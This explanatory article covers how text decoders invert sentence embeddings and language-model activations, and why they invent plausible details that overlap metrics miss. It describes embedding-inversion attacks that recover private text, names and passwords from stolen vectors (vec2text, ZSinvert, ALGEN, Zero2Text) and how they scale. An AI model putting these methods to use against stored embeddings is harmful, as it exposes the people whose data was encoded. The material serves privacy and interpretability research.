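# Fabrication by text decoders: how embedding inversion invents plausible content and why validity checks miss it

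## How a sentence becomes a vector and how a decoder turns it back into text

A text decoder is a model that generates text from a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector normally comes from a second model, which computed it from an earlier piece of text. Search systems store many such vectors because computers compare lists of numbers much faster than they compare documents, and every language model produces vectors internally as it processes text. An attacker who has stolen a store of vectors might use a decoder to recover the original text, and a researcher might use one to learn what a model was representing when it gave a strange answer. The decoder's output is usually fluent, but that doesn't mean the original text supports it.

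### Encoders, embeddings and activations

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a fixed number of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) writes this as e = φ(x), where x is the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), φ is the encoder, and e, the embedding, is a point in a space of d dimensions. Each token starts as its own vector, and each layer of the network mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. After the last layer, many encoders average the token vectors into one. A sentence of 32 tokens, around 25 words, might become 768 numbers, which The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* puts at about 3 kilobytes. That is far more storage than the sentence needs, but no single number means anything on its own. Training a retrieval encoder requires only that texts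 with related meanings get nearby vectors.

An activation is also a vector computed from text, but nobody designed it as a summary. A language model passes its input through the same kind of layers, and at each layer it holds one vector per token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. Researchers who decode them usually take one vector from one layer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the vector at the last token, where the model has processed everything before it. The model uses that vector to help predict what comes next, so the vector may well keep a name only where the name is useful for that prediction.

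The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each vector has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. If w = (2, −2, 1) replaces v, the products add up to 0, and so the cosine is 0. Doubling u to (2, 4, 4) doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1. How high a cosine must be to mean much depends on the encoder.

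### How a decoder writes

A decoder defines a probability for every possible text given the vector, p(text | vector), and it builds that probability one token at a time:

p(x | e) = p(x₁ | e) · p(x₂ | x₁, e) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, e) · …

At each step the decoder assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, picks one (the most likely, or a random draw), and appends it to the text. If the text so far ends in "hosted by", the decoder gives some probability to "Carl", some to "Billy", some to "the", and so on. It is unlikely to leave a gap, because the texts it learned from have no gaps.

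Training needs pairs of vector and text, which are easy to produce by running the encoder over a few million sentences and keeping each sentence with its vector. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the true tokens, where p is the probability the decoder gives each one. With natural logarithms, a true token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this loss treats all tokens equally, so a host's surname weighs no more than the word "the". During training the decoder also receives the true earlier tokens at each step, but in use it receives the tokens it has already generated, so a wrong first name affects the text that follows.

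Decoders differ in how they take in the vector. *Vec2Sent* (Kerscher and Eger, 2020) attaches it to every word its decoder takes as input. Morris and colleagues use a small network to expand it into a sequence of 16 vectors, which the model can process much as it would words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with a placeholder token and replaces that token's vector with the activation.

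### Inverters, autoencoders and verbalizers

An inverter learns from embeddings that somebody else's encoder produced, typically for search, and the encoder doesn't change. Kerscher and Eger wanted to find out what information sentence encoders keep, so they trained one decoder for each of nine encoders on 1.4 million news sentences of at most 15 tokens. Morris and colleagues, who were concerned with privacy, trained on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. Their method, vec2text, writes a first draft, then re-encodes and corrects it over several rounds.

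In an autoencoder the encoder and the decoder train together, so the vector takes a form that the decoder can use. The best-known current example for sentences is SONAR, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, built for 200 languages. They started from NLLB 1B, a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. In ordinary machine translation the decoder can look back at a separate vector for every token of the source. Duquenne and colleagues closed that route. They average the encoder's outputs into a single vector, and the decoder attends to that vector alone at each step. The training loss has three parts:

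L = L_MT + 0.1 · L_MSE + 0.01 · L_DAE

L_MT is the cross-entropy for writing out a translation of the sentence. L_MSE is the squared distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, which training reduces so that sentences with the same meaning get similar embeddings in every language. L_DAE, the denoising term, is the cross-entropy for restoring a sentence from a damaged copy. Its weight is tiny because copying can make embeddings of different languages drift apart. When Duquenne and colleagues added plain copying at full weight to the translation loss, the model rebuilt its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap, explained below) of 94.6 out of 100, but the error rate for picking out a sentence's true translation among near-misses rose from 19.6% to 65.7%. With the final mixture of losses, the model rebuilds sentences at a BLEU of only 32.4.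 Fine-tuning the decoder alone, on vectors drawn at random from the line between a sentence and its translation, raised that to 41.7. The loss of exact wording is therefore deliberate, and a changed word in SONAR's output need not be a fault of the decoder. Duquenne and colleagues also warn that correct information in the output may come from the decoder's own language modelling rather than the embedding.

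Activation verbalizers, the third family, put a language model's internal vectors into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes Activation Oracles in this family, which are trained with a method called LatentQA to answer arbitrary questions about an activation. Zhao and colleagues train a verbalizer to write out the source text first and leave any questions to a separate model. Natural language autoencoders write a free-form description, and a second network then tries to rebuild the activation from it. The correct output is less clear here than for an inverter, which should return the embedded sentence. A description of an activation has no reference text to match, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training with summaries of the preceding text, written by another model, as a stand-in.

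### What counts as fabrication

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence about a film award, slightly shortened here: "Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002." A decoder could turn its vector back into an accurate sentence, such as "On March 9, 2002, the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards took place with Carl Reiner as host," or a vague one, such as "An award ceremony took place." It could also name the wrong host: "Billy Crystal hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002."

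The third contains a fabrication, a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. Papers also call this confabulation or hallucination. The fabricated version reads as well as the accurate one, and Crystal could plausibly have been there, since he is a comedian who has hosted the Oscars many times.

A decoder fabricates when it states something the source text doesn't, even if the statement is true. The longer Wikipedia passage behind the example places the ceremony at the Hyatt Regency Century Plaza. If a decoder added the hotel when decoding the short sentence, that would be fabrication, because the sentence doesn't mention a hotel. The standard is strict because people decode a vector to learn what the text contained, and a lucky guess about the event isn't evidence of that.

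Omission is a different failure from fabrication. The vague decoding leaves out nearly everything but asserts nothing false. Accuracy scores alone don't distinguish the two failures, as a test by Zhao and colleagues shows. They asked for the patient's name in 250 one-sentence clinical summaries. A verbalizer trained by LatentQA gave the right name in 9% of cases and a wrong one in 90%. Their own inverter, before its final stage of training, recovered almost none of the names but supplied a false one in only 6%. (Their count of false names includes bare initials and placeholders, some of which wouldn't mislead anyone.) The verbalizer scores slightly better on accuracy, but a doctor would surely prefer the inverter because it gives far fewer false names.

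Garbled output is a different kind of failure, because the reader can see that something went wrong. Kerscher and Eger decoded a news sentence that quotes a person named Stoller. The vector from LASER, one of the nine encoders, came back as "inger adds", an obviously garbled name. The vectors from QuickThought and InferSent came back as "spector adds" and "bernstein adds", which read like normal reporting. Garbling can also be hard to spot. Morris and colleagues report a clinical note in which "Rhona Arntson" came back as "Rhona Arpson", and a reader without the original could easily take Arpson for a real surname. A single output can also contain both kinds of error. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show a source text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The natural language autoencoder's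 description of the activation gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are false and they contradict one another, though the last seems to preserve the end of the true surname.

### On and off the data manifold

The vectors of real texts fill only a small part of the vector space. This part is called the data manifold, and it can be pictured as a thin curved surface inside a much larger room. For example, the vectors u and v from earlier both have length 3. Suppose an encoder only outputs vectors of length 3. The midpoint of u and v is (1.5, 1.5, 2), which has length 2.92. No text could have produced that midpoint, but a decoder that receives it will still output text.

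Noise, blending and arithmetic can all push a vector off the manifold. Kerscher and Eger tried a sentence version of the well-known word-vector example "king" minus "man" plus "woman". They took the vector of "he is a doctor", subtracted "his name is robert", added "her name is julia" and decoded the result. The expected text is "she is a doctor".

| | Decoded text supported | Decoded text unsupported |
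|---|---|---|
| **Vector on the manifold** | Duquenne and colleagues decode the SONAR vector of a long sentence about a diabetes researcher. "Chair" becomes "chairman" and "cautioned" becomes "warned"; every name and place survives. | Kerscher and Eger decode the unaltered QuickThought vector of the sentence quoting Stoller, and the speaker becomes "spector". |
| **Vector probably off the manifold** | The doctor sum in QuickThought's space decodes to "she is a doctor". | The same sum in LASER's space decodes to "she is a nurse". |

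The "probably" is needed because nobody has mapped the manifold, and a vector that no text produced may still lie on it or very near it. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) draws random vectors from around a question's SONAR vector and decodes them. After filtering, the results include grammatical paraphrases that keep the question's meaning. Some of those shifted vectors may lie where another wording of the same question would have landed.

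A vector can also be wrong even though it lies on the manifold. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) describes a model that reads the SONAR vectors of the sentences so far, each 1,024 numbers long, and predicts the vector of the next sentence. SONAR's decoder then turns that vector into text. If the predicted vector exactly matches that of some other sentence, even a flawless decoder will produce that other sentence. This error comes from the prediction, and no test of whether the vector looks normal could find it.

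### Four ways to score a decoding

Exact match is the share of decodings identical to the source. BLEU compares runs of one to four consecutive words in the decoding with those in the source and combines the four matching rates into a score out of 100. Token F1 compares the sets of tokens in the two texts, ignoring order. It balances the share of decoded tokens that occur in the source against the share of source tokens that occur in the decoding. Claim-level support has to be judged by a reader, usually another language model. Lek and colleagues use such a model to split a text into separate claims and label each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source for each claim labelled supported or contradicted. They define assertion risk as the proportion of claims labelled contradicted or unsupported.

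The three decodings of the Directors Guild sentence score as follows when we count whole words and ignore capitals and punctuation. The claims at issue are which event it was, when it took place and who hosted it.

| Decoding | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reworded | no | 50 | 0.81 | 0 of 3 |
| Vague | no | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Wrong host | no | 84 | 0.86 | 1 of 3 |

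The fabricated version scores higher than the accurate one on both overlap measures, and the vague version, which contains no falsehood, scores zero. Overlap measures reward copied words, so they penalize a false name as much as a harmless synonym, or less if the synonym comes with a change of word order. Zhao and colleagues compare only proper nouns and numbers, which helps, but their score still combines invented details with missing ones. In their example, the source has Alice, Paris and 2024, and the decoding has Alice and London. The score is 0.4, lowered partly by the invented London and partly by the missing year.

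The claim-level count measures fabrication directly, unlike cosine similarity or the fraction of variance explained. The latter is the standard score for natural language autoencoders and measures how well the second network rebuilds the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that it compares vectors, not claims. The judge behind the claim-level count can make mistakes, and activations pose a harder problem: a model may have inferred something about its user that the text never states, and a verbalizer that correctly reports the inference is penalized. Lek and colleagues therefore present their measure as showing how well the source text supports a description, not how well the description captures the model's internal computation.

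## The view that the vector holds the text and a good decoder recovers it

Morris and colleagues conclude from their experiments that owners should protect embeddings as carefully as the text itself. They treat decoding as the recovery of source text that the vector still contains. If they are right, a decoder that writes the wrong name has not yet recovered the right one, and fabrication is an engineering problem that better decoders will solve.

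They state the task as a search. Given a vector e from an encoder φ, find the text whose own vector has the highest cosine with e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

The source text scores a perfect 1, so the search succeeds if it is thorough enough and no other plausible text scores as high. Whether another text can match that score depends on how much detail the encoder keeps.

### How much text a vector could hold

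A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, by the count in The Gradient. For the text, picking one token out of a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most log₂ V bits, which is about 17 bits for the 128,256 tokens that recent Llama models use. A text of 32 tokens therefore needs at most 543 bits, or roughly 2% of the space. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turn the same reasoning into an upper limit on the number of tokens, L, that a vector of d numbers with b bits each could hold:

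L ≤ d · b / log₂ V

For the 768-number vector the limit is about 1,450 tokens, which is several pages of text.

Kuratov and colleagues also tested how close a real vector can come to such a limit. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, kept the language model fixed, and tuned the vector's entries until the model predicted the text's tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy. For words drawn at random from a dictionary, the maximum was 792 tokens. But the vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The number of tokens a vector can hold therefore depends on how predictable the text is, and a long text full of stock phrases can use less of its capacity than a short list of names.

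This makes the recovery view possible but doesn't prove it. Kuratov and colleagues tuned each vector for one text, whereas an encoder has to compute a vector for any text in a single pass. They note that compression systems with trained encoders rarely get beyond a factor of 10 without losing something. An encoder that gave every text the same 768 numbers would also have 24,576 bits of capacity, but its vectors would contain no information about the text. Retrieval training may not reward an encoder for keeping a surname. The Gradient explains that some loss is certain because the layers of a network discard information (one common operation sets every negative number to zero) and later layers can't restore it.

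There is also evidence that counting bits is the wrong way to predict recovery. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits. That leaves 6,144 bits, still eleven times what 32 tokens need. Yet the BLEU score of vec2text fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, and from 63.1 to 20.7 on NFCorpus, a medical collection. Search with the rounded vectors worked about as well as before. Recovering the exact wording may depend on small differences between the numbers that search doesn't need, or the decoder may have failed because it wasn't trained on rounded vectors. Seputis and colleagues point out that an attacker could train on rounded vectors. Testing a decoder trained that way would help to decide between the two explanations.

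### How vec2text works

The best evidence for the recovery view is that vec2text recovers texts word for word. Morris and colleagues train one model to make a first guess at the text and a second to improve it. Trying every candidate would be impossible, since even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens.

The first model, the inverter, starts from T5-base, a language model that reads one sequence of vectors and writes a text. The small network that expands the embedding for T5 has this form:

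EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

W₁ is a matrix that mixes the d numbers of the embedding, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₂ is a larger matrix that expands the result. GTR-base, an open search encoder, produces vectors of 768 numbers. For these, the expanded output has 12,288 numbers, which the method cuts into 16 vectors of 768. T5 reads these 16 vectors as pseudo-tokens, which correspond to no particular words, and writes a draft.

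The attacker then runs the encoder on the draft to get its vector, ê. The second model, the corrector, takes four inputs:

- the target vector e
- the draft's vector ê
- the difference e − ê, which shows in what direction the draft is off
- the words of the draft

Each of the three vectors goes through its own expansion network and becomes 16 pseudo-tokens. With a draft of 32 tokens, the corrector takes 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors as input and generates a complete new text. Morris and colleagues ran the inverter over the training texts, embedded the resulting drafts, and trained the corrector to generate the true text from each. The corrector learns to make one correction, but in use it can correct its own output repeatedly.

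The example is a Wikipedia sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen, Germany. His name is correct in every round.

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
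| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first two rounds contain believable fabrications, a false date and a false town. Both are gone by the third round, and the fourth restores a missing comma. The example illustrates the recovery view, since comparing vectors was enough to remove the false details.

A corrector that follows a single draft can get stuck, so the strongest version keeps b drafts at once. In each round, the corrector generates b replacements for each draft, and the method embeds all b² candidates, drops duplicates and keeps the b closest to the target. With b = 8, each round reduces 64 candidates to 8. The method accepts a new text only if its cosine with the target is higher than the previous round's, and Morris and colleagues stop after at most 50 rounds. They treat a cosine of exactly 1 as proof that the attacker has found the source,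 because they assume two texts almost never share a vector.

### What it recovered in 2023

Morris and colleagues first tested the method on GTR-base vectors of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, the kind of text they had trained it on.

| Stage | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 31.9 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
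| 50 corrections, several drafts at once | 97.3 | 92.0% |

An earlier decoder based on the language model GPT-2 scored a BLEU of 1.0 on the same test. The 92% result was surprising at the time, and Seputis and colleagues say they checked it partly because it surprised them.

Two further experiments suggest that T5 is doing more than guessing likely Wikipedia sentences. In the first, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never sees the vector of its own draft. After 50 rounds with a single draft, it got 4.2% of the passages exactly right, against 52.0% for the normal corrector. In the second, they replaced the first draft with random tokens. After 20 rounds, the method still recovered 50.0% of the passages exactly, compared with 51.6% from a proper draft. The detail must have come from the target vector, since the starting text contained none of it.

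The exact-match rate also limits how common underdetermination can be, where several texts fit one vector about equally well. If two equally likely passages shared a vector, a decoder could pick the right one only half the time. Such ties can't be common if the decoder is right 92% of the time, so for most of these passages only one plausible text fits the vector.

Members of Morris's team had shown in earlier work that two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing any words. Morris and colleagues found no sign of this problem in their vec2text tests, but they allow that their model may have learned to avoid writing the implausible texts that would cause it. The experiment shows only that the vector determines the text for a decoder trained on Wikipedia passages. This qualification makes little difference for privacy, because an attacker usually knows what sort of text a company stores.

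The same paper tested hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database, again cut to 32 tokens. The database contains no real names, so the test used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. Vec2text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, while its first draft alone recovered 11% of full names. A decoder could hardly reach 89% by guessing the inserted names. However, Vec2text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. It was most reliable on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" and least reliable on specific details, such as "hypoxic" or the time at which staff stopped a patient's ventilation, which are presumably what a doctor would most want to have right.

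### Length and domain

Scores fall on other kinds of text. Morris and colleagues tested a decoder on BEIR, a benchmark of search datasets, using vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder. The decoder had been trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens from the MS MARCO collection. Seputis and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the released decoder, on 200 texts per dataset.

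| Dataset | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M (news-related tweets) | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
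| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 127.4 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| TREC-News (news articles) | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The BioASQ texts at the bottom of the table are eight times as long as the Quora texts at the top, so the difference in results doesn't show that vec2text can recover questions but not biomedical text. Some of the other results allow a fairer comparison.

Length matters a great deal even when the texts come from the same source. On MS MARCO passages of about 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% exactly, with a BLEU of 83.4. On passages of about 81 tokens, using a decoder trained separately for that length, the figures were 8.0% and 55.0. Domain matters less in this benchmark. Around 73 tokens, the familiar MS MARCO texts scored 59.6 and the two unfamiliar datasets of that length scored about 45, a gap of 15 points. In the repeat, the gap between MS MARCO and Climate-FEVER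 was only 3 points. Among the texts of around 128 tokens, BioASQ scored higher than ordinary news in both studies, so its low score is probably due mostly to its length.

Recovery was much worse for clinical notes than for Wikipedia passages, even with the same encoder and the same 32-token length. BLEU dropped from 97.3 to 55.6 and exact recovery from 92% to 26%. Notes full of abbreviations and symbols differ from Wikipedia much more than a biomedical abstract differs from a web page, so domain can matter a lot when the text is unusual enough.

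### What the 2025 reproduction adds

Seputis and colleagues used the decoders that Morris and colleagues had released, so their study checks the measurements but not the training. They reproduced the main result, recovering 94.0% of 1,000 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, with a BLEU of 98.5. Their 81-token results on MS MARCO also matched the original almost perfectly, at 8.1% exact and a BLEU of 54.3. Several of their BEIR scores were lower. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used decoders with more training for some tests and samples of as few as 90 texts for some datasets, which would make those scores less reliable.

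The decoder that Morris and colleagues had trained on 32-token MS MARCO passages was not public, so Seputis and colleagues tried the 128-token decoder on 32-token passages. It recovered 4.8% exactly, whereas the 32-token decoder had recovered 60.9% with the same encoder and collection. Most of the texts that the 128-token decoder got wrong must therefore have been recoverable from their vectors, which supports the recovery view.

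The same decoder did better on 81-token passages than on 32-token ones, though it scored 95 on the even shorter Quora questions. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation. One possibility is that a Quora question is a complete text, while a passage cut at 32 tokens usually breaks off mid-sentence, which the decoder would seldom have seen in training. Whatever the cause, a bad decoding is weak evidence that the detail is missing from the vector. This supports the recovery view but also makes it hard to refute, because its supporters can always attribute a failure to the decoder. Seputis and colleagues also found that more searching helped, with scores rising both with more rounds and with more drafts per round.

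They also tried passwords from a leaked list, 1,000 at each of three strengths. Passwords are a good test because a language model has little basis for guessing a string like "jdysfguda18". Without special training, the 128-token decoder recovered exactly 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR decoder recovered none, for unclear reasons. Some of the easy passwords are common words followed by a number, so part of the 36% may be guesswork, but the medium ones would be hard to explain that way. At least one commercial encoder therefore preserves some strings that have almost no meaning.

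### Newer commercial encoders

Companies have since switched to other encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new inverters and correctors for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers per vector) and Mistral's mistral-embed (1,024), and for GTR-base as a reference. They trained on the roughly 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. For the test, they collected 800 texts in each of five categories, keeping only texts of 60 to 80 characters to prevent length from distorting the comparison as it does in BEIR. They allowed up to five corrections and kept one draft at a time. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

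| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The 9.0% for GTR-base on Wikipedia and the 92% from 2023 come from very different attacks. For the 92%, Morris and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages of exactly the length they tested, ran 50 rounds and kept several drafts at once. Elaasar and Lopes warn against reading their own results as a replication. Their figures give a rough idea of what an attack that uses less compute achieves on unfamiliar text. Against a current commercial encoder, it still recovered nearly half of the health-related instructions.

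Text-embedding-3-small has larger vectors and scored higher, which fits the capacity argument. But larger vectors didn't always go with higher scores. On paraphrased instructions, GTR-base had a BLEU of 24.4, while mistral-embed, whose vectors have a third more dimensions, had 13.8. The encoders also differ in training data and design, so the differences in score can't be attributed to vector size alone.

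It is unclear why health-related instructions were recovered so much more often. Elaasar and Lopes mention that many of them may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". A decoder could complete such a pattern partly from its training rather than from the vector. One could measure this by giving the decoder no vector, or the vector of a different text, and counting how often it still got words right. The study includes no such test, so it can't separate what came from the vector from what the decoder would have written anyway. It also used only one training run per encoder, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

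### Recovering the meaning instead of the words

Vec2text needs a new decoder for every encoder, and each decoder takes one to five million training texts, according to *ALGEN* (2025). The method that *ALGEN* proposes needs only a small set of leaked pairs of text and vector. The attacker trains a decoder for their own encoder, then learns a linear map from the victim's vectors into that encoder's space. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked pairs and adjusts such a map while it searches. The paper adds that every known reconstruction attack requires either access to the encoder or a set of leaked pairs. A vector therefore "holds" its text only for someone who can find out how the encoder assigns vectors to texts.

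Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, give up on exact wording and build a method, ZSinvert, that works on any encoder the attacker can query. It has three stages:

1. An ordinary language model receives the prompt "tell me a story". For each of 30 partial texts it proposes 30 possible next tokens. The method embeds every extended text and keeps the 30 closest to the target vector, whether or not the language model considers them likely.
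2. The search starts again with a prompt that asks for a sentence similar to the best result so far.
3. A correction model reads the candidates and writes its best guess at the original. The second and third stages then repeat.

Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model on candidates for 400 passages from a single encoder and used it unchanged on three others. After nine repetitions, which took 90 seconds on one graphics processor, the average token F1 was between 50 and 60 out of 100 for all four encoders. A typical decoding has the same facts in a different sentence. For example, one source text gives the price of removing a 45-foot tree as about $450, and the decoding has the same height and price in a different order.

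For GTR vectors, the third stage raised token F1 from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowered the cosine with the target from 0.94 to 0.87. The correction model does not receive the target vector as input. It gets more of the words right by using rough candidates to generate what the original text probably was, which is less direct than decoding the vector.

To test decoding on sensitive material, Zhang and colleagues decoded emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, without the correction model. They showed GPT-4 each original with its decoding and asked whether the decoding leaked any information about the email. The answer was yes for 82% to 92% of the emails, depending on the encoder. The encoder with the highest leakage, 92%, had the lowest token F1, 21.6. In one case, an email congratulating someone on a promotion to "MD" was decoded as ungrammatical text that still mentioned the congratulations,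 the promotion and the title. But one correct detail is enough for a yes, no matter how many false ones accompany it. This makes the test a sensible measure of privacy risk, because a thief may need only one secret, but it doesn't measure how much of a decoded email a reader can believe.

It is also uncertain how far the recovery view extends to activations. *Rep2Text* (2025) retrained vec2text to decode the activation at a text's last token. It did about as well as the paper's own method on familiar kinds of text, but worse on unfamiliar ones. The paper suggests that comparing activations may give the corrector less useful feedback than comparing embeddings. Since the corrector accounts for nearly all the exact matches in the 2023 results, losing that feedback would remove the strongest reason to expect exact recovery.

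### What a partial score leaves open

A decoding that exactly matches its source can't contain an unsupported claim. The recovery view is therefore largely right for short, familiar text, at least when the attacker searches thoroughly. Most of the other results are partial scores, and decodings with the same partial score can contain very different amounts of fabrication.

Elaasar and Lopes show two example decodings, which may not come from the scored set. In the first, a sentence about a novel's publication in London in 1847 comes back with the same publisher, place and year in a different order. In the second, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults comes back as a question about its symptoms and treatment, dropping the adults and adding treatment. Both decodings fail the exact-match test, but only the second contains anything the source doesn't support. Elaasar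 and Lopes did not count errors in names, numbers or other details separately, so their tables can't show which kind of error is more common.

The BioASQ result shows roughly how much of a decoding could be invented. Morris and colleagues report a token F1 of 59.5 on those texts, and their decodings were generally within three tokens of the right length. When the decoding and the source are equally long, that score means that about 40% of the decoded tokens, or around 50 in a text of 127, have no match in the source. The score of 42.7 from Seputis and colleagues would mean more than 70. Some of these tokens must be harmless synonyms. Others could be a wrong drug, dose or result, and neither study counted these errors.

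## The view that the decoder's language model supplies what the vector lacks

The obvious source of the unmatched tokens in a decoded biomedical abstract is what the decoder has learned about how such texts are usually written. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) describes one common kind of decoder as an ordinary language model with a vector attached to its input at every step. Without the vector, it can still write fluent text. The decoder prior is what it would tend to write on its own.

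On this view, the vector often determines the subject of a text, and the decoder's language model fills in many of the details. A stronger language model would then make fabrications more convincing but not rarer.

### How the prior chooses between texts

Bayes's rule shows how the vector and the prior combine. There are two ways to write the probability that a text and a vector occur together:

p(text | vector) · p(vector) = p(vector | text) · p(text)

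Dividing both sides by p(vector), which is the same for every candidate text, leaves

p(text | vector) ∝ p(vector | text) · p(text)

The last factor is the prior. The factor before it, the likelihood, measures how well a text fits the vector. For two candidate texts A and B, the rule becomes a comparison of ratios:

p(A | vector) / p(B | vector) = [p(vector | A) / p(vector | B)] · [p(A) / p(B)]

If A and B fit the vector equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the prior alone chooses between them.

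Hypothetical numbers for the film award example show how much the fit matters. Suppose the prior makes Billy Crystal ten times as likely a host as Carl Reiner in sentences about award ceremonies. If the vector fits Reiner twice as well as Crystal, Crystal is still five times as likely. If it fits Reiner a thousand times as well, Reiner is a hundred times as likely.

In principle, two texts should rarely have exactly the same vector, so an ideal decoder could tell Reiner from Crystal by a tiny difference in the numbers. A real decoder has learned from limited examples and misses many small differences, so it treats texts with nearby vectors as fitting about equally well. If it hasn't learned to read a surname from the vector, the effect is the same as if the encoder had discarded the surname.

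### Why training rewards a guess

Cross-entropy training does not reward the decoder for leaving a detail unspecified, because the target is always the next token in the source text.

Suppose that a decoder can't distinguish the vectors of many training sentences that differ only in the host. One name appears in 30% of them and 14 others in 5% each. If f is the frequency of each name and q the probability that the decoder gives it, the average loss on the name is

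loss = −Σ f · log q

The loss is lowest, at 2.46, when q equals f for every name. Suppose the decoder instead puts 90% of its probability on the word "someone" and divides the other 10% among the names in the right proportions. This would show a reader more accurately how little the vector reveals about the name. But each name would then have a tenth of its earlier probability, so the loss would rise by log 10, or 2.30, to 4.76. Because training reduces the loss, it shifts the decoder's probability from "someone" to the names.

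A vague sentence has the same problem, because "An award ceremony took place" is the correct output only for the vector of that exact sentence. The argument also applies to a verbalizer trained on questions and answers, unless the training answer to some questions is that the activation isn't enough to tell.

The decoder's probabilities are accurate here, since it gives the likeliest name 0.3 and that name is right 30% of the time. But the decoder writes only one name, so its text doesn't show this uncertainty. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that an oracle's answers also come without any measure of confidence. They asked four oracles to recover a secret word that fine-tuning had put into a model. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one was the most accurate method they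 tried, and the scores were also the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities can therefore contain useful information about uncertainty that the written answer omits.

### A constructed example with four open details

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it outputs the most likely host and is right 30% of the time. No other rule does better without more information. Sampling the name from the same probabilities gives the right host only 12.5% of the time.

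Suppose the sentence has four such details: the host, the city, the date and the winner. They are independent, and the most likely answer for each has a probability of 0.3. A decoder that picks the most likely answer each time gets all four right with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and invents 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 details on average.

| Invented details in the sentence | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
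| 1 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 26.5% |
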